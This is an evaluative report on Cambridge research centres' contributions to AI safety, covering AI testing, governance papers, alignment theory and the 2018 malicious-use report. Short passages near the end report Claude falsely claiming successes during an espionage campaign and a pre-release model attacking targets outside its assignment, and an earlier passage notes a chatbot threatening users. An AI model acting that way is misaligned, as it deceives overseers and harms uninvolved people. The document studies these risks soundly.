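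Citations can help separate papers that other researchers used from those they ignored, but in a small field many citations come from colleagues. Lalitha Sundaram and Luke Kemp, two of the CSER researchers who wrote the 2025 review, had each led papers that it cites. Those citations were appropriate, since the papers were about the field under review, but they are weak evidence of influence outside CSER. Riedel and Deibel compared citation counts with the most discussed topics on Twitter, which are not necessarily the most important.

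Some of the writing meant for policymakers never appears in a journal, so a count based on Scopus, which consists mainly of journal articles, would probably leave it out. Two examples are *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to Parliament on extreme risks that five people prepared on CSER's behalf, and the 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, which CSER's Shahar Avin helped to write.

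## Close reading: the research nearest to AI safety

The Cambridge centres came closest to AI safety in their research on testing AI systems, checking the companies that build them and aligning the systems with human goals. CFI has its strongest claim to credit in testing, where its staff worked first on simple game-playing agents and then on language models. The governance papers proposed measures that companies and lawmakers now use, but researchers from many institutions wrote those papers. The best-known alignment research came from Berkeley, and CFI was one of its several funders.

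### Animal tests for AI agents

CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme compares the minds of humans, other animals and machines. According to CFI's *Kinds of intelligence*, the programme ultimately aims to map the space of possible intelligences. The researchers hope this will help people predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, and judge its benefits and risks. Some of the programme's projects, such as those on creativity and consciousness, have little to do with safety, but its work on testing is much more closely related.

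That work included the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition. Psychologists who study animals often put food where an animal can reach it only by using a particular ability. In the cylinder test, for example, the food lies inside a transparent tube with openings at the sides. An animal that heads straight for the food hits the wall, so it has to move away from the food first to reach an opening. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020), Crosby, Beyret and colleagues described how they rebuilt such experiments in a simulated arena. An AI agent received an image of the arena, could move forwards or backwards and turn left or right, and earned a reward for reaching food.

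The organisers designed 300 tasks with three variants each, for a total of 900 tests. An agent passed a test if its total reward at the end was above a set threshold. Sixty teams spent four months training agents. They could build any practice arenas, but they never saw the tests and learned only how many their agent had passed. This secrecy mattered because an agent that has practised a test may pass it by repeating a sequence of moves. In *Challenge Accepted*, McGill, Beyret and Halina (2019) wanted a direct comparison with animals, which also face each experiment without having seen it before.

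For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple program that moved towards the colour of food and away from the colour of harmful objects. The table shows the share of tests passed in six of the twelve categories. The average includes only teams that beat this program overall.

| Category | What the agent has to do | Tests | Simple program | Best team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-mazes | Choose between two visible options | 69 | 72.5% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
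| Radial mazes | Remember which paths it has already searched | 54 | 7.4% | 51.9% | 30.5% |
| Support and gravity | Predict where falling food will end up | 27 | 40.7% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| Detours | Go round an obstacle to reach food | 45 | 0.0% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Object permanence | Keep track of food that has gone out of sight | 90 | 0.0% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| Tool use | Use objects to get at food | 126 | 0.8% | 9.5% | 3.4% |

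Most teams used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, repeatedly trained his agent, watched how it behaved on his own tests and adjusted the training. For instance, he gave it a small reward for moving upwards, which taught it to look for ramps. Even the best agents were reliable only in the introductory tests and some of the mazes.

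The gravity results show why a score alone can mislead. The average team did worse than the simple program, which knew nothing about gravity. When Crosby and colleagues watched the agents, they found that many did not recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained with food on the ground. The agents may therefore have failed for a reason unrelated to gravity.

Researchers later gave some of the tests to children. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) compared the results of 59 children on 40 of the tests, four from each of ten groups, with those of the competition's ten best agents and of language models. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which introduced a similar environment for an agent with limbs, called the competition results disappointing. The best agents did significantly worse than a child in every group except finding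 food, judging quantities and coping when the simulated lights went out. The comparison is rough for any one ability because each group had only four tests, and the children had also spent years moving around the real world.

CFI can take credit for the competition. The paper acknowledges its Leverhulme grant, and all six authors gave CFI as an affiliation, including three at the Imperial spoke. The competition's contribution to safety is less certain. Crosby and colleagues presented the tests as a step towards agents with animal-like general intelligence, so the tests might speed up building capable AI as well as checking it. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reviews how researchers had used the environment and lists new learning methods for agents, models of animal learning and comparisons with people, but not alignment.

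### From test scores to abilities

It was hard to tell from the competition's scores why an agent had failed a test. An agent that didn't fetch food from behind a wall may have forgotten the food, misjudged the route or never seen it. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) tried to separate such causes. They used a statistical model to infer each agent's abilities from its pattern of passes and failures, using 69 of the competition's simpler tests and the results of 68 agents whose designs they did not know.

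In a hypothetical example, an agent reaches distant food in plain view but fails when the same food is behind a low wall. It succeeds again when the wall is transparent. Distance and steering can't explain the failure, so the agent probably loses track of things it can't see. The researchers could then expect it to fail in other arenas with hidden food, which they couldn't predict from a percentage score for the whole competition.

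By then DARPA, the American military's research agency, was funding the Kinds of Intelligence programme's RECOG-AI project, which ran from 2021 to 2023. The project set out to build a framework and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for measuring what AI systems can do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER wrote with Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues on the related question of how to measure the generality of natural and artificial intelligence.

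### General scales for language models

The most developed version of this approach is a set of scales for language models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, started from the observation that a model can solve very hard mathematical problems and still get some basic arithmetic wrong. An average score of 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark gives almost no help in guessing which questions the model will get right. Their method, ADeLe, rates questions and models on the same scales:

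1. The researchers wrote instructions for rating how much a question demands on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, used the instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.
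3. The model under test answers the questions. For each scale, the researchers keep only questions on which no other demand is higher, and calculate how often the model succeeds at each level.
4. They fit a curve to these success rates. The model's ability is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success.
5. To predict performance on a new question, a small program uses the question's ratings to estimate the chance that this model will answer correctly.

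The curve in the fourth step has this general form, where *k* sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (demand − ability)))*

One of the researchers' examples is a logic question: if every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E, what follows about A and E? The correct answer is that nothing does. They suggest the question might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds. Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in logical reasoning and 5 in modelling other minds, and *k* is 1. Its chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e), or about 27%. Its skill in modelling other minds doesn't help because the question doesn't require it. If its logical ability rose to 5, the chance would be about 73%. These abilities are invented, and the program in the fifth step uses all the ratings together.

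The ability estimate is meant to stay the same when the mix of questions changes. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions dominated by that subject. If the researchers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its average score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

The ratings also exposed problems with existing benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service examination intended to test logic also required a good deal of several other abilities, and that three tests of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to tell strong models from weak ones. This matters for safety because a company might cite a low benchmark score as evidence that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and that evidence is weak if the benchmark mostly tests something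 else.

### How well the scales predict

Zhou and colleagues compared their ratings program with two alternatives. One used a standard numerical summary of the words in each question. The other was a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which they trained to predict success from the text. Training the ratings program took about four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The four seconds don't include rating the questions.

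They gave each method two scores. The first is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The second is the calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates. The table gives weighted averages for 15 language models.

| Questions predicted | Ratings | Word summary | Trained language model |
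|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (error 0.01) | 0.81 (error 0.03) | 0.84 (error 0.04) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (error 0.02) | 0.74 (error 0.05) | 0.79 (error 0.08) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (error 0.04) | 0.48 (error 0.11) | 0.69 (error 0.12) |

The ratings held up best on unfamiliar material, where safety testers most need predictions. But the averages obscure a weaker result for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.710 for o1 and the trained language model 0.704, and the ratings had a clear advantage only in calibration. Zhou and colleagues thought this was partly because their battery had too few questions hard enough for the strongest models. Most advanced models now reason this way, so the scales need harder questions before they can give much warning about the systems that worry safety researchers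 most.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o's ranking score is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. Ranking scores do not measure the percentage of correct predictions, so the preprint does not support the 88% figure.

The institutions also gave different accounts of who did the research, which *Nature* published on 1 April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) called it a study led by the University of Cambridge. Microsoft described its own researchers working with Princeton and Valencia, and left Cambridge out. Seven of the 26 authors listed CFI as an affiliation, according to the paper's supplementary file. They include Lexin Zhou and José Hernández-Orallo, two of the three corresponding authors, who both also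 listed other institutions. CFI staff clearly did a large part of the research, but it is unclear whether Leverhulme money paid for any of it. Microsoft acknowledged support from its own grant programme.

Some people outside the team have used the scales. *Scales++* (2025) used 16 of them to pick small sets of test questions, so that evaluation takes less computing power. Most of the evidence that large developers are interested comes from Microsoft, which helped produce the research. On his website, Hernández-Orallo lists AgentGuard, a new project with Microsoft Research Asia. He also lists a CFI project on benchmarks for AI agents, with money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety.

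The scales measure what a model can do, but many safety questions are about what it tends to do. A model that can deceive its users may never do so, or may do so only when the stakes are high. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the co-authors, described plans to measure such tendencies and use them to predict which situations are unsafe. It also acknowledged that better measurement could help developers find and fix their models' weakest abilities, which might speed up AI development.

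### The argument about an AI race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what happens when politicians and companies describe AI development as a race. They distinguished the dangers of this rhetoric from the dangers of a real race and of someone winning it.

Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. A government that believes its rivals are about to gain a decisive advantage has less reason to share safety research or discuss common rules, and its critics at home can seem to be helping the other side. The rivals hear the same talk and draw the same conclusion, so talk of a race may help to start one. In a real race, developers who stop for tests risk falling behind those who don't. If one side wins, it might hold power that nobody else can check. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project for the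 common good instead.

Later events support their account of racing better than their account of rhetoric. In February 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google and Microsoft announced rival chatbots within a day of each other. Microsoft's chatbot soon threatened some of its users, and the company had to limit the length of conversations. This looks like the corner-cutting they feared, but ChatGPT's popularity and the money at stake are enough to explain it without political rhetoric.

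Governments have given mixed evidence about the effects of race rhetoric. In July 2025, the White House called its national AI strategy *Winning the Race*, the language that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned against. In the same document, it called for research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of advanced models for national security risks. The United States and China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, after years of talk about a race between them. Race rhetoric therefore does not rule out safety work or agreements, though it may weaken them. Testing this would require separating the effect of the rhetoric from that of the rivalry itself, which is difficult because the two usually grow together.

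The paper has given critics of the race a clear argument, but it recommended that leaders change how they speak, and the most powerful government in AI has not done so.

### Checking what developers claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways for competing AI developers to check each other's safety claims, which would make it easier for them to trust one another. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and two other leading authors, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, worked at CSER. Nearly sixty people from about thirty organisations wrote the report, so the Cambridge centres can claim only part of the credit. Avin and Brundage had also worked together on the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

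The authors argued that ethical principles are of limited use if outsiders can't tell whether a company follows them. Suppose a developer claims that it tested a model for dangerous chemical advice before release. A regulator needs to know who ran the tests, on which version and with what results. The report proposed ten mechanisms for checking such claims, some for institutions and others for software or hardware. Several of them are now in use:

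| Mechanism | How it helps | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Experts try to make a system misbehave | OpenAI recruited outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release in 2023 |
| Outside auditing | Someone other than the developer checks its claims | British and American government institutes tested some new models before release in 2024 |
| Bounties | The public earns rewards for finding flaws | Twitter ran a contest to find bias in its image-cropping software in 2021 |
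| Sharing incidents | Developers learn from one another's failures | The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents |
| Computing power for universities | Academics can examine large systems themselves | The United States began a pilot scheme for shared research computing in 2024 |

Hernández-Orallo, a CFI researcher, also helped carry out one of the mechanisms by taking part in the GPT-4 exercise. The hardware proposals have made less progress. One of them, for secure chips that could prove how a company had run a model without revealing its secrets, is still mostly a subject for research.

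It is harder to show that the report caused these changes. Its authors borrowed red teams and bounties from computer security firms, which had used both for years. But several authors worked at OpenAI, so the proposals had supporters inside a company that could adopt them. Some developers would have used several of these practices anyway, but the report probably helped turn separate practices into a standard list of what a responsible developer should do.

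### Computing power as a point of control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Belfield and colleagues identified the chips used to train AI models as something governments could control without having to inspect the models. Anyone can copy data or software almost for free, but a large computing centre is hard to hide. Officials can count chips and deny them to particular buyers, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The 19 authors included Avin and others at Cambridge, and staff from OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

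They described three ways a government could use this control. It could find out who is training powerful systems, for instance by keeping a register of chips or requiring cloud companies to report very large customers. It could direct computing power towards useful purposes, such as public research. It could also enforce rules, perhaps by denying chips to a developer that broke them.

A reporting threshold shows how this works in practice. Engineers estimate the arithmetic needed to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

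*6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations*

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold. It was below the American threshold for reporting to the government, 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden set in October 2023 and President Trump abolished in January 2025.

The 2024 paper cannot have led to either threshold, because Biden's order came before it and European negotiators had agreed on their law in December 2023. American limits on selling advanced chips to China date from 2022. Some of the paper's authors had argued for regulating computing power before these decisions, so their earlier advice may have mattered, but the paper mainly explained and organised existing policies. Its more ambitious proposals, such as an international register of chips, have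 not become general practice.

The authors recognised that control over computing power could threaten privacy and give governments too much power, and they advised against applying it to small users. Another weakness is that computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. CFI's own research on measurement provides some evidence of this, as Zhou and colleagues found clear improvements in reasoning in models with as few as 7 billion parameters that had learned from the answers of a much larger one. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would miss such models but would catch the large model they learned from.

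### Alignment at Berkeley and the theory of decisions

CFI's value alignment project belonged to its Berkeley spoke, under Stuart Russell. His group's central idea was that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described a person and a robot that share a goal only the person knows. The robot has to work out the goal from what the person does, so it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction.

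The same group's *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) used this idea to explain why a robot might let someone switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 20 units of harm. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 8, or −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets a well-informed person decide, the person will allow the action only if it would do good, so the expected value is 6. The robot therefore does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off. This reasoning fails if the robot becomes certain of the goal, or if the person often makes mistakes.

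Alignment researchers have widely discussed and extended this work, but CFI deserves only a small share of the credit. The 2016 paper appeared in June, four months before CFI opened. When Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley that August, it had about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, plus research grants from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. A paper from Berkeley or the Oxford spoke should count towards CFI only if its acknowledgements list Leverhulme funding.

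Developers of language models have not fully adopted the Berkeley approach. They train models on human judgements, mainly with a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. In its usual form, that method trains a model to score highly against a single estimate of what people prefer, without keeping the model uncertain about the goal in the way the off-switch argument requires.

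Huw Price applied his own subject, decision theory, to the alignment problem. He organised conferences on decision theory and the future of AI with Yang Liu of Cambridge and Stephan Hartmann of Munich, and these led to a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*. The philosophers discussed cases that are rare for people but could be ordinary for software. Suppose two exact copies of a program must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets $4 and the other gets nothing.

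A program gains a dollar by refusing, whatever the other copy does, so under one standard theory it should refuse. But identical programs will make the same choice, so both would end up with $1 when they could have had $3. Under a rival theory, the program should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and cooperate. An AI system that runs in many copies, or whose code others can read, could face such choices often, and its designers would want to know how it will behave. The conferences let philosophers and alignment theorists work on the question together. This work has had little practical use so far, because developers train their models on examples and feedback and do not choose a decision theory for them.

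## Case study: the 2018 report on malicious use of AI

In February 2018, CSER, Oxford's FHI, OpenAI and others published a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. A year later, OpenAI tested one of the report's ideas by delaying the release of its language model GPT-2. Shahar Avin of CSER was one of the report's two leaders, but 22 of the 26 authors worked outside Cambridge. Cambridge's share of the credit is 7% under one simple rule and 50% under another.

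### The workshop and the authors

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". FHI, CSER and CFI organised the workshop together, according to an appendix to the report. Miles Brundage, then at FHI, and Avin chaired it. The 36 participants included lawyers, weapons specialists, and staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. Jaan Tallinn and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attended under CSER's name. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, also took part.

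On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and small groups then discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the subject needed a research agenda and voted on which measures seemed useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others did more research, wrote a draft and sent it to all the participants and other experts for comment.

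Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. The affiliations in the report also add up to 14 institutions if each university counts once. Eight authors gave Oxford as their first affiliation, four gave Cambridge and three gave OpenAI. The others came from organisations including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights; the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; and Endgame, a computer security company.

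The report lists its authors in order of contribution, with Brundage first and Avin second. The two were also the contacts for questions about the report. CSER's other authors, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield, come 16th to 18th, which suggests that they contributed much less. CSER therefore supplied half of the leadership, some of the organising and a modest part of the rest. A grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for some of the work.

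### The argument

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* defined malicious use loosely, as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, by about early 2023. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety. Malicious use belongs to AI safety in the broad sense but is not an alignment problem, because an AI system that does exactly what its user wants can still cause harm if the user is a criminal.

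"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" begins with the features of AI that matter for security. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person can, and copies of it can repeat the task many times. It may also do the task better than any person. Its operator can stay anonymous and far from the victims. AI researchers publish openly, so other people can soon copy a new method. AI systems also have weaknesses, such as misreading images that people recognise easily. Most of these features are as useful for good purposes as for bad ones; for example, a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives.

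*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that, without better defences, AI would change threats in three ways. AI would expand existing threats by enabling more people to carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets. It would introduce new threats, including attacks that no person could manage alone and attacks on AI systems themselves. It would also make the typical attack more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

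"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" argued that attackers had always had to choose between a few careful attempts and many crude ones, and that AI would make that choice less necessary. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a fraudster spends £20 worth of time tailoring a message to one person, and one message in 50 succeeds. Each success costs £1,000, so only wealthy victims are worth the trouble. If software can write equally convincing messages for 10p each, a success costs £5 and almost anyone becomes a worthwhile target.

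They applied this reasoning to three domains:

| Domain | Existing threat that could grow | New threat |
|---|---|---|
| Digital security | Fraud tailored to each victim | Attacks on weaknesses peculiar to AI systems |
| Physical security | Drone attacks by small groups | Swarms of drones too large for people to steer |
| Political security | Propaganda and state surveillance | Realistic fake recordings of politicians |

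*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not predict whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. It expected defenders to do well where a solution was visible, needed little new coordination and suited the interests of the people who had to adopt it. Email providers, for instance, had good reasons to build spam filters. The report said that protecting people from manipulation would probably be much harder than protecting computers from intrusion.

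They made four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and reduce malicious uses of AI.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee harm.
3. The AI field should borrow good practice from fields with more experience of these problems, such as computer security.
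4. A wider range of people should join the discussion, including civil society, businesses, national security experts and the general public.

These recommendations are so general that many later measures could seem to follow from them. The authors' questions for further research were more specific. They asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, or share some results only with trusted groups, and whether a central provider could let customers use an AI system without giving them the system itself. They also wanted developers to make extensive use of red teaming, which Brundage, Avin and Belfield promoted again in their 2020 report on checking developers' claims.

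### Reception by lawmakers and researchers

In April 2018, two months after the report came out, the House of Lords committee on AI recommended that applicants for AI research grants should have to show that they had considered how others might misuse their work. This resembles the report's second recommendation but is more precise. However, the committee had been collecting evidence since the previous summer and could have reached the same conclusion independently.

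Jack Clark of OpenAI, the report's third author, raised the subject in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in April 2018. That September, the subcommittee's leaders named malicious use as one of four main challenges from AI, along with job losses, privacy and bias. The report plausibly had some influence on them through Clark's testimony, but naming the challenge did not commit anyone to act on it.

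In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, went further and required researchers to describe the wider effects of their work, including possible harms. This put part of the second recommendation into practice. But another group of computer scientists had proposed much the same thing in March 2018, so the organisers had at least one other source for the idea.

The best evidence that the report influenced a decision comes from OpenAI, where Clark and two other authors worked.

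### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Soon after the report came out, OpenAI adopted a charter saying it expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. No other prominent AI laboratory was making this argument in public at the time, according to Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based partly on interviews with AI researchers.

OpenAI had a chance to act on the 2018 report when it developed GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text. GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, about thirteen times as many as its predecessor. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version, a scientific paper and some of the code. It withheld the larger versions and the training data because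 it feared that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had also proposed borrowing.

In May, OpenAI described its approach as staged release. A laboratory publishes a small version, watches how people use it and gives others time to study the risks before it decides whether to publish a larger one. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave OpenAI's own account of the method. Brundage had moved to OpenAI by then, and Clark was also one of the authors. The four versions came out over nine months:

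| Date of release | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI meant to base its decisions on what people learned along the way. In August, it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but it was prepared to change this plan if a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason to.

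Shevlane judged the experiment a partial success. Malicious users had to wait about four to seven months longer to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2, and several research groups kept back their own larger models until OpenAI had released its own. But in August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version without waiting for OpenAI. The computing needed to reproduce GPT-2 cost only about $25,000 to $50,000, the training text came from public web pages, and a team at Google's cloud computing service was keen to help for free.

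The 2018 report was one of several causes of the GPT-2 experiment. Shevlane credited it with making malicious use a more concrete category and with asking whether researchers should delay some publications. A co-author who worked at OpenAI told him that "talk is cheap" and that doing something about publication was harder than saying people should. This is fairly direct evidence that at least one person involved saw GPT-2 as a way to put the report's ideas into practice.

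But some OpenAI staff had been thinking about the problem before the report came out. A senior member of the laboratory told Shevlane that colleagues grew more worried as GPT-2 improved and began to write convincing fake news about Brexit. Some urged him not to release it before the American elections of November 2018. He also wanted to start changing publication habits before more dangerous models arrived, and saw that Google was working on similar technology. None of these reasons depended on the Oxford workshop. Without the report, OpenAI would probably still have hesitated over GPT-2, though its staff might have been less prepared.

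The direct benefit to safety was probably small. When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for work that others could replicate so easily, but that it might set a precedent. In 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own online service. This was close to the central provider that the 2018 report had discussed, and it gave OpenAI much more control than staged release had. But companies already sold other AI services this way in 2018, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to do the same.

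### How the forecasts turned out

The authors presented their scenarios as plausible illustrations and gave no probabilities, so the scenarios can't be scored exactly. The deadline is also uncertain, because the authors looked five years ahead but the University of Cambridge's news story for the launch, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, extended the forecasts to a decade. Much of the best evidence dates from between five and ten years after the report. Even accurate forecasts would show only that the authors understood the dangers, not that they reduced them.

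In digital security, the authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they expected one soon. They also suggested that attackers might eventually use AI to impersonate people in video calls. In early 2024, the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with fake versions of his colleagues.

An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is an even better fit for the report's central argument, that AI would let attackers do much more with the same human labour. Anthropic believed that a group working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Outsiders had little means of checking this estimate, which came from the company whose product the attackers had used. Only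 a few attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

Tests also suggest that AI's cyber abilities have kept growing. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that new models were doing better at its cyber tasks than the earlier trend had implied. In September, it described simulations in which it had switched off the cyber safeguards of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results support the 2018 report's forecast of AI's abilities, but they do not measure real attacks. The September result also concerns a danger that the report left out, which is that a model might attack targets nobody asked it to attack.

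The report's forecasts about physical security have a more mixed record. Cheap drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, and both sides have fitted some of them with software that can follow a target without a pilot. But the report warned particularly about small groups and lone attackers, who seem to have relied mainly on drones that people steer. Such groups were already using piloted drones in 2018, so the spread of drones alone does not confirm a forecast about AI. The launch story also warned that attackers could crash whole fleets of driverless cars, but no such attack is publicly known.

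In political security, the evidence that AI can persuade people is stronger than the evidence that it has changed political events. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This supports the 2018 report's expectation that AI would make persuasion cheap and effective. However, propagandists also have to get people's attention, which is harder than in a study whose participants have agreed to take part.

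Fake recordings have appeared in real campaigns too. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice. But researchers at the Alan Turing Institute who studied that year's elections found no clear evidence that AI-generated fakes had changed a result. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had expressed uncertainty about how far automated social media accounts shaped public opinion, and that caution still seems right.

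### Objections and the authors' replies

Security researchers already knew about many of the dangers. Several of the report's examples came from their experiments, and 62% of people surveyed at the Black Hat security conference expected attackers to use AI within a year. Ian Goodfellow, a well-known AI researcher, had warned about the "malicious use of AI" in 2016, the earliest use of the phrase that Shevlane found. Gregory Allen, one of the report's 26 authors, had co-written a 2017 report on AI and American national security that covered similar topics.

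Brundage and colleagues acknowledged this earlier work but argued that nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent comprehensively. Their reply is fair, because a drone specialist and a fraud specialist might each understand one danger without seeing that cheap automation lay behind both. But it also means they deserve credit more for bringing ideas together than for discovering them.

The scenarios were also speculative. In one, a cleaning robot kills a finance minister. In another, the police detain a man because software has flagged him as a potential threat. Stories like these can make an event feel likely without giving any evidence that it is. The authors acknowledged that some of their scenarios might not be possible within five years and that they still disagreed with one another about a good deal, but they argued that uncertainty was no reason to delay precautions. These caveats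 make it hard to accuse them of overclaiming, but they also make the forecasts hard to prove wrong. The University of Cambridge was less careful in its publicity, which described a "clear and present danger" in the many applications of AI.

Restricting publication also had drawbacks. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, many researchers complained that they could not fully study the risks of a model they did not have. According to Shevlane, OpenAI prioritised preventing the model's spread where this conflicted with giving researchers access. One expert told MIT Technology Review that large models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for identifying the fake text they produced, so withholding them could also weaken defences.

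Other critics suspected OpenAI of exaggerating the importance of its own work. Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which brings the laboratory attention and scientific credit. One researcher mocked the decision by pointing out that GPT-2 was only slightly better than the previous best model on a standard test of word prediction. Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had used staged release for a model of its own. He applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned "all the fanfare".

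*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had anticipated some of this criticism. It described the benefits of open research and asked when secrecy might be justified, without proposing a general rule. It also warned against using concern about misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is competition, and said that anyone who restricted publication should explain why in public. OpenAI explained its decision on GPT-2, but this didn't persuade the critics who suspected its motives.

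A harder objection to answer is that a delay achieves little when anyone with $50,000 can repeat the work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* conceded that limits on sharing code were unlikely to succeed fully, but argued that responsible disclosure, more secure systems and greater awareness could together reduce the risk from less capable attackers. A delay of a few months helps only if people use the time to prepare, and for GPT-2 there was little misuse to prepare for.

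### Cambridge's share of the credit

The institutions emphasized their own roles when describing the report. CRASSH, which had hosted CSER at the start, headlined its notice as a CSER release, though the text also mentioned Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute announced a report "involving several of our researchers" and listed itself first among the institutions.

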